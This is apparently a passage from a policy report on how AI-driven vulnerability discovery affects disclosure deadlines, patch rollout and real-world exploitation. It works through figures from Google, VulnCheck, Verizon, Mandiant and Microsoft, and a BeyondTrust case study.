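If both sides find flaws at a rate of 1 a year, a two-week wait lowers this chance only from 50% to 48%, but a six-month wait lowers it to 30% and a one-year wait to 18%. If attackers still search at the old rate of 0.1 a year, a six-month wait lowers it only from 91% to 86%. Slow fixing therefore matters mainly when attackers have good tools, which is the situation Glasswing was supposed to prepare for.

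Some evidence suggests that others are finding the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes an OpenSSL flaw that another team, AISLE, found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. These rediscoveries were helpful, but nobody can count the ones made by attackers who kept quiet.

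A flaw can also become known while maintainers are working on the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, described such a case in August 2026. Developers had shared a patch for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with the release following in a week or two. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that within about ten minutes, a website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could find the exploit from only a rough description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that a rumour of a security problem seems to be enough for attackers.

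This is one maintainer's account, and the timing may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws. He also knows the software well and knew that a flaw existed, whereas an attacker following rumours will waste effort on false ones. But his experiment fits the CyberBinGym results, in which GPT-5.6 needed little more than a hint of where to look.

If he is right, embargoes are weaker than they appear. An embargo works only if people who don't know the details can't use the flaw. Open-source maintainers often have to discuss, test and merge a fix in public, and Tran and colleagues found that the fix usually appears more than two weeks before the advisory. The simplest remedy is to develop security fixes in private and release them as soon as they are ready. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists this among Madhavapeddy's proposals, along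 with continuous releases and "virtual patching", which uses a filter in front of the software to block the attack until the real fix arrives. However, private development excludes the volunteers who would otherwise test the fix.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, two of the organisations that report the most closely watched flaws shortened their deadlines. One was Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It had given developers 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 to install it. It now publishes details 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team believes that attackers with language models are more likely to find a flaw before it publishes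 the details, and can work out an attack from a patch so quickly that another month of secrecy gives users false confidence. It also now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a disclosure deadline of 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others. These deadlines apply to reports made from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The old 90-day policy was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, which Anthropic says is no longer true.

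A shorter deadline for fixing flaws would help more if AI sped up rediscovery. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws, and other people rediscover each one at a rate of 0.06 a year, roughly what RAND found in the first year. Others would find about 15 of the flaws within 90 days and about five within 30 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, they would find about 138 within 90 days and 48 within 30. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would then let developers fix about 90 more flaws before others found them, compared with about ten more at the slower rate, provided that developers met the deadline.

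If developers don't fix a flaw by the deadline, publication reveals it to every attacker while it is still unpatched. In this example, the shorter deadline does more harm than good if developers miss it for more than about 90 of the 1,000 flaws that they would have fixed by day 90. The real limit is probably lower, because some of the people who rediscover a flaw are honest researchers. Open-source developers are currently far from meeting this limit. Even if all 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard were for the 1,862 reports that outside firms had checked, two-thirds of those reports would remain unpatched, though some are recent.

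Software companies made a similar objection when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a strict deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people. The phased schedule partly answers the first concern. The second is harder to answer because Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is reasonable, but severity does affect how much harm follows, and a team with too little time should fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic's two deadlines reflect this better.

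Deadlines put pressure on developers, which only helps if they can add staff or move them from other work. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Anthropic's new deadlines don't cover unreviewed findings such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic will agree a separate schedule for software that is hard to update. It also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. The policy that the new deadlines amend, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), committed Anthropic to trying to agree on a pace the project could sustain before sending it large numbers of findings. Limiting reports protects maintainers but lengthens the queue, and no deadline removes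 the shortage of people to fix flaws.

### Can AI write the fixes too?

Models may also be able to repair the flaws they find. In the DARPA competition, the systems together patched about four flaws for every five they found. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

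The comparison suggests that ownership matters more than the ability to write a patch. But Anthropic did not say how many patches the tool proposed, how many of them customers rejected, or how many later failed. Anthropic also includes a candidate patch with its reports where it can, but its dashboard counts only flaws that maintainers have patched, whoever wrote the fix. Without an acceptance rate, readers cannot tell how much of the maintainer's five hours these patches save.

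OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote computers, shows why that time is hard to eliminate. Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach before logging in, even when an administrator had disabled the feature. Anthropic reported this and supplied patches. OpenSSH 10.5 included a fix, but Claude found two ways around it, and the maintainers and Anthropic had to make further changes, which shipped in version 10.6 (Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026)). Even experienced maintainers with AI help had released an incomplete fix. Claude caught the problem, so models can evidently help review patches as well as write them. Relying on a model as the only reviewer is riskier, because a model that checks its own patch may repeat the mistake it made when writing it.

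Pesoli and colleagues point out that a maintainer can review one security fix by hand, but a hundred are hard to understand because each may change how the program behaves for some users. They recommend sending each patch with a statement of the rule the old code broke, a test, and a note of what might stop working. Well-funded developers can already handle large volumes of fixes. For example, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026.

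Some changes make many individual fixes less urgent. The OpenSSH work reduced the code that strangers can reach by about a fifth, without anyone having to find the flaws in it. Mozilla's logs show AI agents repeatedly trying one way of escaping Firefox's restrictions and failing because of an earlier change to the browser's design. A maintainer with little time may do better to make one such change than to work through the next ten reports.

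Money would help if it reached the people who fix the flaws. At $100 an hour and five hours per fix, Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations would pay for 8,000 fixes, nearly twice the number of reported flaws that remained unpatched in November. But the donations are not earmarked for those fixes, and people who know the code are hard to hire quickly. Many maintainers do this work at night and on weekends and may not be able to leave their jobs for a short grant. Anthropic also gives open-source developers free access to Claude and supports Alpha-Omega's efforts to help them sort reports.

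Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on open-source software pay for finding, checking and packaging, and send maintainers only tested fixes. In the made-up example, volunteers would then do only the last five hours of work, which no one else can do.

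## How long do users stay exposed after a fix is published?

A fix protects only the people who install it. Some computers get it within a day, others get it after months, and a few never do. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, so an exploit could appear on day 1, and each group of users would be exposed to it until they installed the fix.

### From browsers to hospital equipment

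Firefox is close to a best case, but its users can't install an update until Mozilla releases it. Given the 19-day median wait for a release that Xiao and colleagues measured, an exploit on day 1 would have worked against nearly all Firefox users for about 18 days. After the release, exposure depends on how often people restart their browsers.

Employers usually control updates on office computers. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service, installs them across an organisation in stages. Xiao and colleagues report that a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and that the service doesn't force a restart until day 11. The old code runs until the restart, so if an exploit appears on day 1, a user who delays restarting could be exposed for ten days. Xiao and colleagues think most organisations patch more slowly than this.

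Company servers take longer to patch. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median must cover only the flaws they fully fixed, since they left most of them unfinished. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

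Firewalls and remote-access gateways connect a company's network to the internet, so attackers can reach them directly. Organisations fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in such devices, in a median of 32 days, according to ASIS International's coverage of Verizon's 2025 report.

Slow patching was normal long before AI. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, tracked the web-server software of medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018, using version numbers recorded in old copies of their websites. The sample covered more than 150,000 organisations, and 57% of them were running software with severe flaws in an average month although a fixed version was available. (The true share may be lower, because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number.)

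Hospital scanners, factory controllers and cheap connected devices are the hardest to update. Some have to run continuously, and others can be updated only during scheduled maintenance or when the manufacturer supplies new firmware. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL was disclosed in 2014, web server operators could update quickly, but owners of industrial controllers that contained the same code had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild, test and ship its own version. This took weeks, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

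| Systems | Measured delay | Exposure to an exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox in early 2026 | Median of 19 days from visible fix to release | About 18 days, plus the wait for a restart |
| Office computers on Windows Autopatch | 90% have the patch by day 7, forced restart on day 11 | Up to 10 days |
| Firewalls and remote-access devices | Median of 32 days, with 54% of flaws fully fixed | About a month or longer |
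| All systems with flaws on CISA's list | Median of 43 days, with 26% of flaws fully fixed | About six weeks or longer |
| Equipment that gets no updates | No end date | Until somebody replaces or disconnects it |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Firefox row measures time from when the fix becomes visible, the Autopatch row from when Microsoft releases the patch, and the Verizon row apparently from when an organisation detects the flaw on its own systems.

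The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median time to close one instance of a flaw (one flaw on one system) stayed at nine days. An organisation needs much longer to close every instance, including those on machines it has forgotten, and an intruder may need only one that is still open. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, and 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

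### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone call organisations "trailing-edge" if they rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They argue that AI raises the risk most for these organisations, because they have so far been protected by a shortage of skilled attackers and those attackers' fear of arrest, rather than by their own defences. Spending little on security was therefore often a reasonable risk.

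On their account, AI weakens both protections. An attacker can leave most of the work to a model, people with little training can attempt attacks, and investigators can no longer recognise culprits by their habits and reused tools. AI also shortens the time from disclosure to exploit and speeds up the search for vulnerable machines. A patch can also point attackers to similar flaws nearby. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in its SharePoint file-sharing software, Chinese state attackers were using a similar, unpatched one.

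Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, is an example of slow patching at a large firm. In March 2017 the Apache project announced a severe flaw in software that Equifax used for its websites. Staff patched their systems within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in on 13 May, about two months after the announcement, and stole records on roughly 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had done neither.

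Developing the exploit faster would have made little difference at Equifax, because the forgotten application was exposed long enough for attackers to break in anyway. The same is true of the slowest organisations generally, as the following comparison shows. The comparison assumes that each organisation installs the fix everywhere on a single day.

| Fix installed after | Exposure if the exploit appears on day 30 | Exposure if it appears on day 1 |
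|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 6 days |
| 43 days | 13 days | 42 days |
| 5 years | 1,795 days | 1,824 days |

Faster exploits more than triple the exposure of an organisation that patches in 43 days, but add less than 2% to the exposure of one that takes five years. So the two parts of Murphy and Stone's argument apply to different organisations. Faster exploits mainly hurt those that patch within weeks, which used to be fast enough. The slowest are in more danger only if AI leads to more attacks, or to exploits for flaws that nobody would have bothered with before.

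The 2026 data support the claim that many organisations patch slowly. They may understate the problem, since Qualys can only record systems that somebody scans, and the worst-defended firms may not scan at all. But the data don't show that small firms suffer most from exploited flaws. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 26% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 31% overall. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the web-server study, reports that busier websites were more likely to have fixable severe flaws, and that finance, healthcare and government did not differ consistently from other sectors. An organisation's size or industry is therefore a poor guide to whether it patches slowly. Verizon's records end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

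*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that attackers delay because building an exploit has a large fixed cost. Its model, compared with data from two million attack signatures, predicts that mass attackers will prefer easy flaws and use only one per version of a program. Anthropic's tests show that this cost has fallen for anybody with a strong enough AI model, to about $2,000 for a Windows kernel flaw. If the theory is right, attackers will start to use flaws they used to ignore.

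Evidence that AI can do the rest of an attacker's work is weaker. Verizon found that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware involved rare ones. Attackers were mostly using AI for familiar methods, which still threaten firms that have not defended against them. There is little evidence either way on tracing culprits.

Murphy and Stone's claim that slow development of fixes was not what kept most systems insecure is harder to defend now than in 2025. They pointed out that developers met the deadline set by Google's Project Zero for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. But by November 2026 open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. An organisation that depends on such software may now have to wait for maintainers to write a fix and then for its own staff to install it.

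### Ways to shorten the gap

Mozilla used to ship a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one small scheduled release in between. In May 2026, it announced that the small releases would become weekly, saying that finished fixes had been waiting weeks to ship (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). In September, it also moved major versions to a two-week cycle, according to it-daily's *Transition in September 2026*.

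If every fix went into the next scheduled release, users would have waited about a week on average under the old timetable and would wait three or four days under the new one. The measured median was 19 days, so the timetable cannot have been the only cause of the delay. Developers commonly test changes in pre-release versions before full release, and a weekly timetable shortens that wait only if they are willing to test for less time. Even a three-day wait is far longer than the hour Mythos Preview took.

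Microsoft's main way of shortening this exposure is "hotpatching", which changes the code in a running computer's memory so that an update takes effect without a restart. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026), organisations typically give users three to five days before forcing a restart. Four companies, each with 30,000 to 70,000 devices, told Microsoft that hotpatching had halved the time they needed to get 90% of devices up to date. Hotpatching became the default for eligible devices managed through Autopatch in May 2026.

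Microsoft reports that, with hotpatching, 81% of its own enrolled devices were up to date within 24 hours, 90% within five days and 95% after nearly three weeks. Reaching 95% had previously taken up to nine months. If every device had the same chance of updating each day, as the earlier exposure formula assumes, a fleet that reached 81% in one day would reach 95% in about two. The last few devices are evidently slow for reasons other than restarts, such as being switched off.

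Hotpatching also can't cover every update. Devices still have to restart in January, April, July and October, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default* (2026). The September 2026 update also required a restart because it changed parts of Windows that hotpatching can't reach, according to Microsoft's *September 2026 Windows security update requires a restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026). That leaves at most seven months in 2026 without a required restart, and excludes July, when Microsoft fixed a record number of flaws.

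Governments can set deadlines for patching. A 2021 CISA directive gave US federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix flaws newly added to its list of flaws known to be exploited, and allowed CISA to set a shorter period for urgent ones. The deadline therefore starts only after attackers have begun to use the flaw. In Qualys's records, organisations had patched just 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw. Counting from the patch's release would make the deadline earlier, but agencies would then have to rush to fix many flaws that attackers never use.

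Private firms are mostly free to choose how quickly they install security updates. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. They propose letting people sue a company that loses their data after neglecting reasonable precautions, and subsidising security audits for small firms. Lawsuits would influence large companies more, since small ones may not know they are breaking a rule.

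An owner who can't patch a system may still be able to protect it with virtual patching, which blocks attacks before they reach the flaw. For example, a filter could keep photographs with overlong captions away from the hospital's imaging server. This works when the attack has a recognisable form and its traffic goes through the filter, and somebody has to understand the flaw well enough to write the rule. A model that is good at building exploits may also be good at finding variants the filter misses, so a filter is better for gaining a few weeks than for protecting a device indefinitely.

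A hospital can disconnect the server from the internet without understanding the flaw. Attackers would then have to get into the hospital's network first, although a stolen password might be enough for that. Firewalls and remote-access gateways, however, have to stay reachable from the internet to work. Owners also have to know what they have connected. Murphy and Stone think AI could keep an up-to-date inventory of a company's machines and would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But each company's network is different, so adapting such a tool takes the skilled staff that these organisations lack.

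It may be easier to have somebody else install the patches. In the web-server study, organisations that used large cloud hosting services were 11% to 20% less likely to run software with fixable severe flaws. Some of that difference could come from more careful organisations choosing cloud hosting. Still, cloud hosting is one of the few measures that don't require a slow organisation to become good at security.

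Xiao and colleagues instead recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. This would help browsers and operating systems, where memory errors do much of the damage, but would do less for packages like those Unit 42 scanned, where few of the flaws were memory errors. Rewriting also takes years, and devices that never receive updates won't get the safer code. For new products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, as Arakas et al. (2026) note in a study of internet servers running software that no longer gets security updates.

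### The cost of haste

In April 2026 Microsoft told organisations to install Windows security updates within three days and to treat a device as critically exposed after seven. Many had allowed 14 or 28 days, according to *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a Microsoft blog post that acknowledges the faster schedule can cause disruption. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* reports that the recommended settings allow a delay of less than three days, a deadline of at most one more day and a grace period of up to two days. With these settings, a device should be up to date within about six days.

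However, waiting can help users avoid faulty updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. The crash showed what can happen when a change reaches every machine at once, though the update was not a fix for a flaw. In a smaller case, an administrator replying to Microsoft's hotpatching announcement reported that the new updates had failed immediately on one model of Panasonic computer.

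Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one update in 500 would cause an outage costing a hospital $1 million, and that the hospital would avoid it by waiting a week for others to discover the problem. Waiting then saves an average of $2,000 per update. If the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw that week is one in 10,000 and an attack would cost $5 million, waiting costs an average of $500, so the hospital should wait. If AI makes attacks ten times as likely, waiting costs $5,000 and the hospital should install the update at once. For a machine that keeps patients alive, waiting may still be better, because an outage there costs far more.

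Better ways to undo a bad update reduce the conflict between installing fixes quickly and avoiding faulty updates. Microsoft can reverse a single faulty change while leaving the other fixes in place, according to *Microsoft evolving Windows 11 vulnerability management*, a repost of a company statement from July 2026. Installing updates in stages also helps if the test group reports problems within hours, but the last machines to be updated stay exposed longest. A hospital should probably update its internet-facing machines early and its bedside equipment late, keeping that equipment behind a filter.

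### More discoveries, more updates

Each flaw that AI discovers creates work for the organisations described here, even though the discovery is a gain for defenders under the asymmetry argument. Microsoft fixed 138 flaws in its May 2026 updates (Petri, *Microsoft May 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates*, 2026), more than 200 in June (The Stack, *Microsoft expands AI security tools, warns busier Patch Tuesdays are ahead*), and more than 600 in July by Axios's count. Microsoft's Pavan Davuluri told Windows users to expect more security fixes in each release because AI was helping to find flaws, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

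Windows security updates are cumulative, so one installation applies every fix released up to that date, even if there are six hundred. An organisation that already installs the monthly update promptly benefits from each extra fix with almost no extra work. One that skips the update leaves attackers several hundred published flaws to choose from instead of about a hundred. The workload grows much faster for organisations that run many separate products, each with its own updates to test.

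Qualys's records suggest that such organisations fall behind when the load rises, even if they patch more. Instances of flaws on CISA's list grew by 78% in a year, from about 296 million to 527 million, though part of the growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Organisations closed roughly 60% more instances within four weeks than the year before, but the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automated systems of the kind Qualys sells. The evidence doesn't quite show a limit, because closures rose a great deal, but organisations were falling behind before AI discovery had added much to the load.

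Users may also install important fixes later if developers release them together with repairs for the many minor flaws that AI tools find. In the web-server study, organisations updated sooner when a release repaired more severe flaws, but later when it also contained minor fixes or new features. NBER suggests that organisations might adopt separate patches for severe flaws more quickly, and that quick, compulsory disclosure of every flaw may help attackers more than it helps organisations that update slowly.

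Releasing a severe fix in its own patch shows attackers which change to study. But mixing it with minor fixes hides it only briefly, now that a model can find it in hours, and could delay its installation for weeks.

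## Are attackers exploiting flaws sooner and more often?

In Anthropic's tests, a model turned some fixes into exploits within hours. If criminals already do this, records of real attacks in 2026 should show more and earlier attacks on known flaws. VulnCheck and Google Threat Intelligence Group both looked for this pattern and found more exploited flaws than before, but neither could show that AI was the cause.

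### VulnCheck's 495 flaws

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of flaws seen in real attacks, 10% more than in the previous six months. It reports a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw's CVE and the earliest evidence of an attack, down from 120 in 2025.

| Earliest evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
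| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years after | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years after | 55 | 11% |

The median suggests that attackers have become a third faster, but VulnCheck's other figures don't suggest a speedup. The share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

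VulnCheck found no increase in early attacks, which matter most to users who patch within weeks, so the median probably fell because of the slower ones. Three in ten of the 495 flaws were more than a year old before anybody reported an attack. When a half-year contains fewer of these, the median falls even if nobody attacks new flaws any faster. Attackers may also have become quicker to exploit flaws that they used to leave for most of a year.

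Meanwhile, the number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. This ratio is a rough estimate of q, the term in the break-even condition for the chance that disclosure leads to an attack, so q seems to be falling. We would expect this if attackers already had more flaws than they could use. But the ratio may understate the eventual harm, since attackers often take months or years to start exploiting a flaw.

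### Do attackers prefer flaws that AI found?

VulnCheck combined Garrity's list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list of AI discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the two lists, or 1.3%. Of the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's Glasswing findings, it knew of one that attackers had used. VulnCheck concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to attract attacks than others, because 1.3% is about the same as the 1.4% for flaws overall.

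The two percentages measure different things, though. The 1.4% is 495 exploited flaws, many of them years old, divided by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year. Attackers exploited only about 200 of those new CVEs (0.6%) within 31 days, though the share for the whole half-year must be somewhat higher. Many of the AI-found flaws were probably new too, because Glasswing started in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI started in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). So the 1.3% for AI-found flaws may be above the rate for other flaws of the same age. It's hard to tell from only 14 cases, because a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2% could easily have produced that number.

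### Google's 141 flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security. As far as Google could tell, attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

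Google also gave monthly averages for zero-days and separately counted the exploited flaws it rates High Risk. The other rows of this table come from subtraction.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | +7 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 | +4 |
| Rated High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | +7 |
| Rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

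N-days therefore account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month, and their number more than doubled. The averages are rounded, so the true share could be closer to half. If Google used the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, n-days and zero-days contributed almost equally to the increase.

Google describes the rise in zero-days as marginal, but at 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 130, compared with a previous record of 100 in 2023, according to Charrier and colleagues. Much of the increase came in August, when attackers used 22 zero-days, compared with an average of between nine and ten in the other seven months. A single month can distort these numbers, and Google warns that vendors' release schedules and individual attack campaigns can also affect them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*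 (2026).

The whole increase was in flaws rated High Risk. A Google analyst told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that exploiting one of these flaws has a direct, notable effect and involves no major obstacles, and that attackers can usually do it reliably and on a wide scale. Attackers may simply have had more of these flaws to choose from, because disclosures of them rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

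But the larger supply probably isn't the full explanation. If 2025 had about 131 High Risk disclosures a month and the number then climbed steadily to 350, the average month of 2026 had about 240, or 1.8 times as many. Attackers, however, exploited four times as many. On that assumption, the chance that attackers exploit a serious flaw has roughly doubled, even though VulnCheck's ratio for all flaws has halved since 2023.

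### Did AI cause the rise?

Google says it is possible that attackers find it easier to use AI to compare patched and unpatched versions and build n-day exploits than to find zero-days. The doubling of n-days is consistent with this explanation, but also with defenders disclosing more serious flaws while attackers worked as they always had.

Most of the direct evidence of attackers using AI is too recent to explain much of a rise between January and August. The exploit_agent framework, which writes and runs exploits from patches without human help, came to light in the quarter before Google's November report. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to break into networks, since at least August, according to Help Net Security. The alert gives no evidence of earlier use. Google's report also covers a pair of flaws in PaperCut's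 server software. The security firm GreyNoise told Google that four days after the flaws were disclosed, someone began a campaign against hundreds of organisations, probably with a language model's help (IT-Administrator, *Google warnt*, 2026).

Attackers can also speed up without AI. Charrier and colleagues noticed that in 2025 a growing number of Chinese espionage groups were exploiting flaws soon after disclosure, and thought the groups had become better at sharing exploits with each other.

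Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the rise in zero-days may be small because AI is not yet good enough to find important ones in large numbers, or because attackers are finding them and keeping them quiet. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are looking. The first is hard to reconcile with the searches of OpenBSD and Firefox, though Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from most attackers. A third possible explanation is that attackers can already find zero-days with AI, but n-days take less effort and work well enough. The one criminal zero-day that Google believes AI helped to build shows that at least some attackers are trying to use AI for zero-days.

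### BeyondTrust

A flaw found by AI shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. BeyondTrust sells software for controlling computers remotely, so anyone who breaks into it may get access to many other machines. Early in 2026, AI agents from the security company Hacktron were scanning business software for variants of older flaws and found one, now called CVE-2026-1731, that let an outsider run commands on BeyondTrust servers without logging in. *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* (Jaiswal and Pedhapati, 2026) gives its severity score as 9.9 out of 10.

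Hacktron's agents found the flaw on 31 January, and the company reported it to BeyondTrust but withheld the technical details so that customers could patch first, according to Intel 471 (2026). BeyondTrust fixed its own cloud service on 2 February. On 6 February it published an advisory and a patch for customers who ran the software themselves. About 8,500 of these customers' systems were visible on the internet, and BeyondTrust had reported no attacks by then, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026).

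Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. The Stack's *Exploitation of critical BeyondTrust bug now underway* (2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr told customers who had not patched to assume that somebody had already broken in.

The cloud customers benefited from the discovery without added risk, because BeyondTrust protected them before the public knew of the flaw. The other customers had to patch before attackers exploited it. A customer who took 32 days to patch, the median in Verizon's data for firewalls and remote-access devices, would have been exposed for about four weeks. By withholding the details, Hacktron gave these customers at most four extra days.

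It's harder to say whether they would have been safer if Hacktron had never looked. The attacks Google reports all came after the disclosure, which suggests that the advisory and the patch attracted them. But state-backed attackers had targeted BeyondTrust's products before, and they can search for variants of an old flaw as Hacktron did. So p, the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway, was probably higher than for an obscure bug in a small package.

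The case doesn't show that attackers used AI. Rapid7 described the flaw as straightforward to exploit, so a skilled person could have done it in four days without AI. Google considers attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

### Why the time-to-exploit figures clash

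Mandiant reported a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days for 2025, which would mean that attacks start, on average, a week before the patch. The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's median of 80 days, which CyberScoop mislabeled as an average, seems to conflict with Mandiant's figures.

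Both figures can be right. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws at these times, counted in days from the patch: −60, −20, 2, 10, 90, 400 and 1,500.

| Flaws counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 275 days | 10 days |
| Only the five attacked after the patch | 400 days | 90 days |
| Only the four attacked before the patch or within a month of it | −17 days | −9 days |

One very old flaw can raise a mean by hundreds of days but barely affects a median. A few attacks that began long before the patch can lower the mean in the same way. In the last row, the mean is negative even though attackers exploited half of the flaws only after the patch. Mandiant's mean of minus seven days therefore doesn't show that most attacks come before a patch.

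Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time CISA took to list a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. In both years, the mean was at least five times the median.

But the choice of statistic can't explain the gap between Mandiant and VulnCheck. VulnCheck's data include 55 flaws that were over four years old at the first known attack. Even if every attack on or before publication counts as day 0, the mean time from publication to first known attack for its 495 flaws is at least 260 days. The two firms must be counting very different sets of flaws.

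Google's and VulnCheck's data probably differ most in their share of zero-days. Google counted 90 zero-days and 127 exploited flaws in 2025, so about 70% of its flaws were zero-days if both counts cover the same set. In VulnCheck's catalogue, attackers exploited only 29% of flaws on or before the day of publication. Apart from time-to-exploit, the metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) come from its own investigations of targeted attacks. If the time-to-exploit figure draws on similar cases, it will include many attacks by spies using zero-days and few on small websites with an old plugin.

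The firms also count from different dates, Mandiant from when a patch is available and VulnCheck from when the CVE is published. Tran and colleagues found that fixes for open-source software usually appear before the CVE, by a median of 18 days. An attack ten days after the fix and eight days before the CVE counts as an n-day attack under Google's definition but as exploitation before publication under VulnCheck's.

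The asymmetry argument depends on the time from a visible fix to the first attack, for flaws that nobody had attacked before the fix. None of these figures measures that time, but VulnCheck's table comes closest. It includes 379 flaws that attackers first used after publication, 20% of them within 31 days and 39% after more than a year. AI exploits built from patches should raise the share attacked within 31 days.

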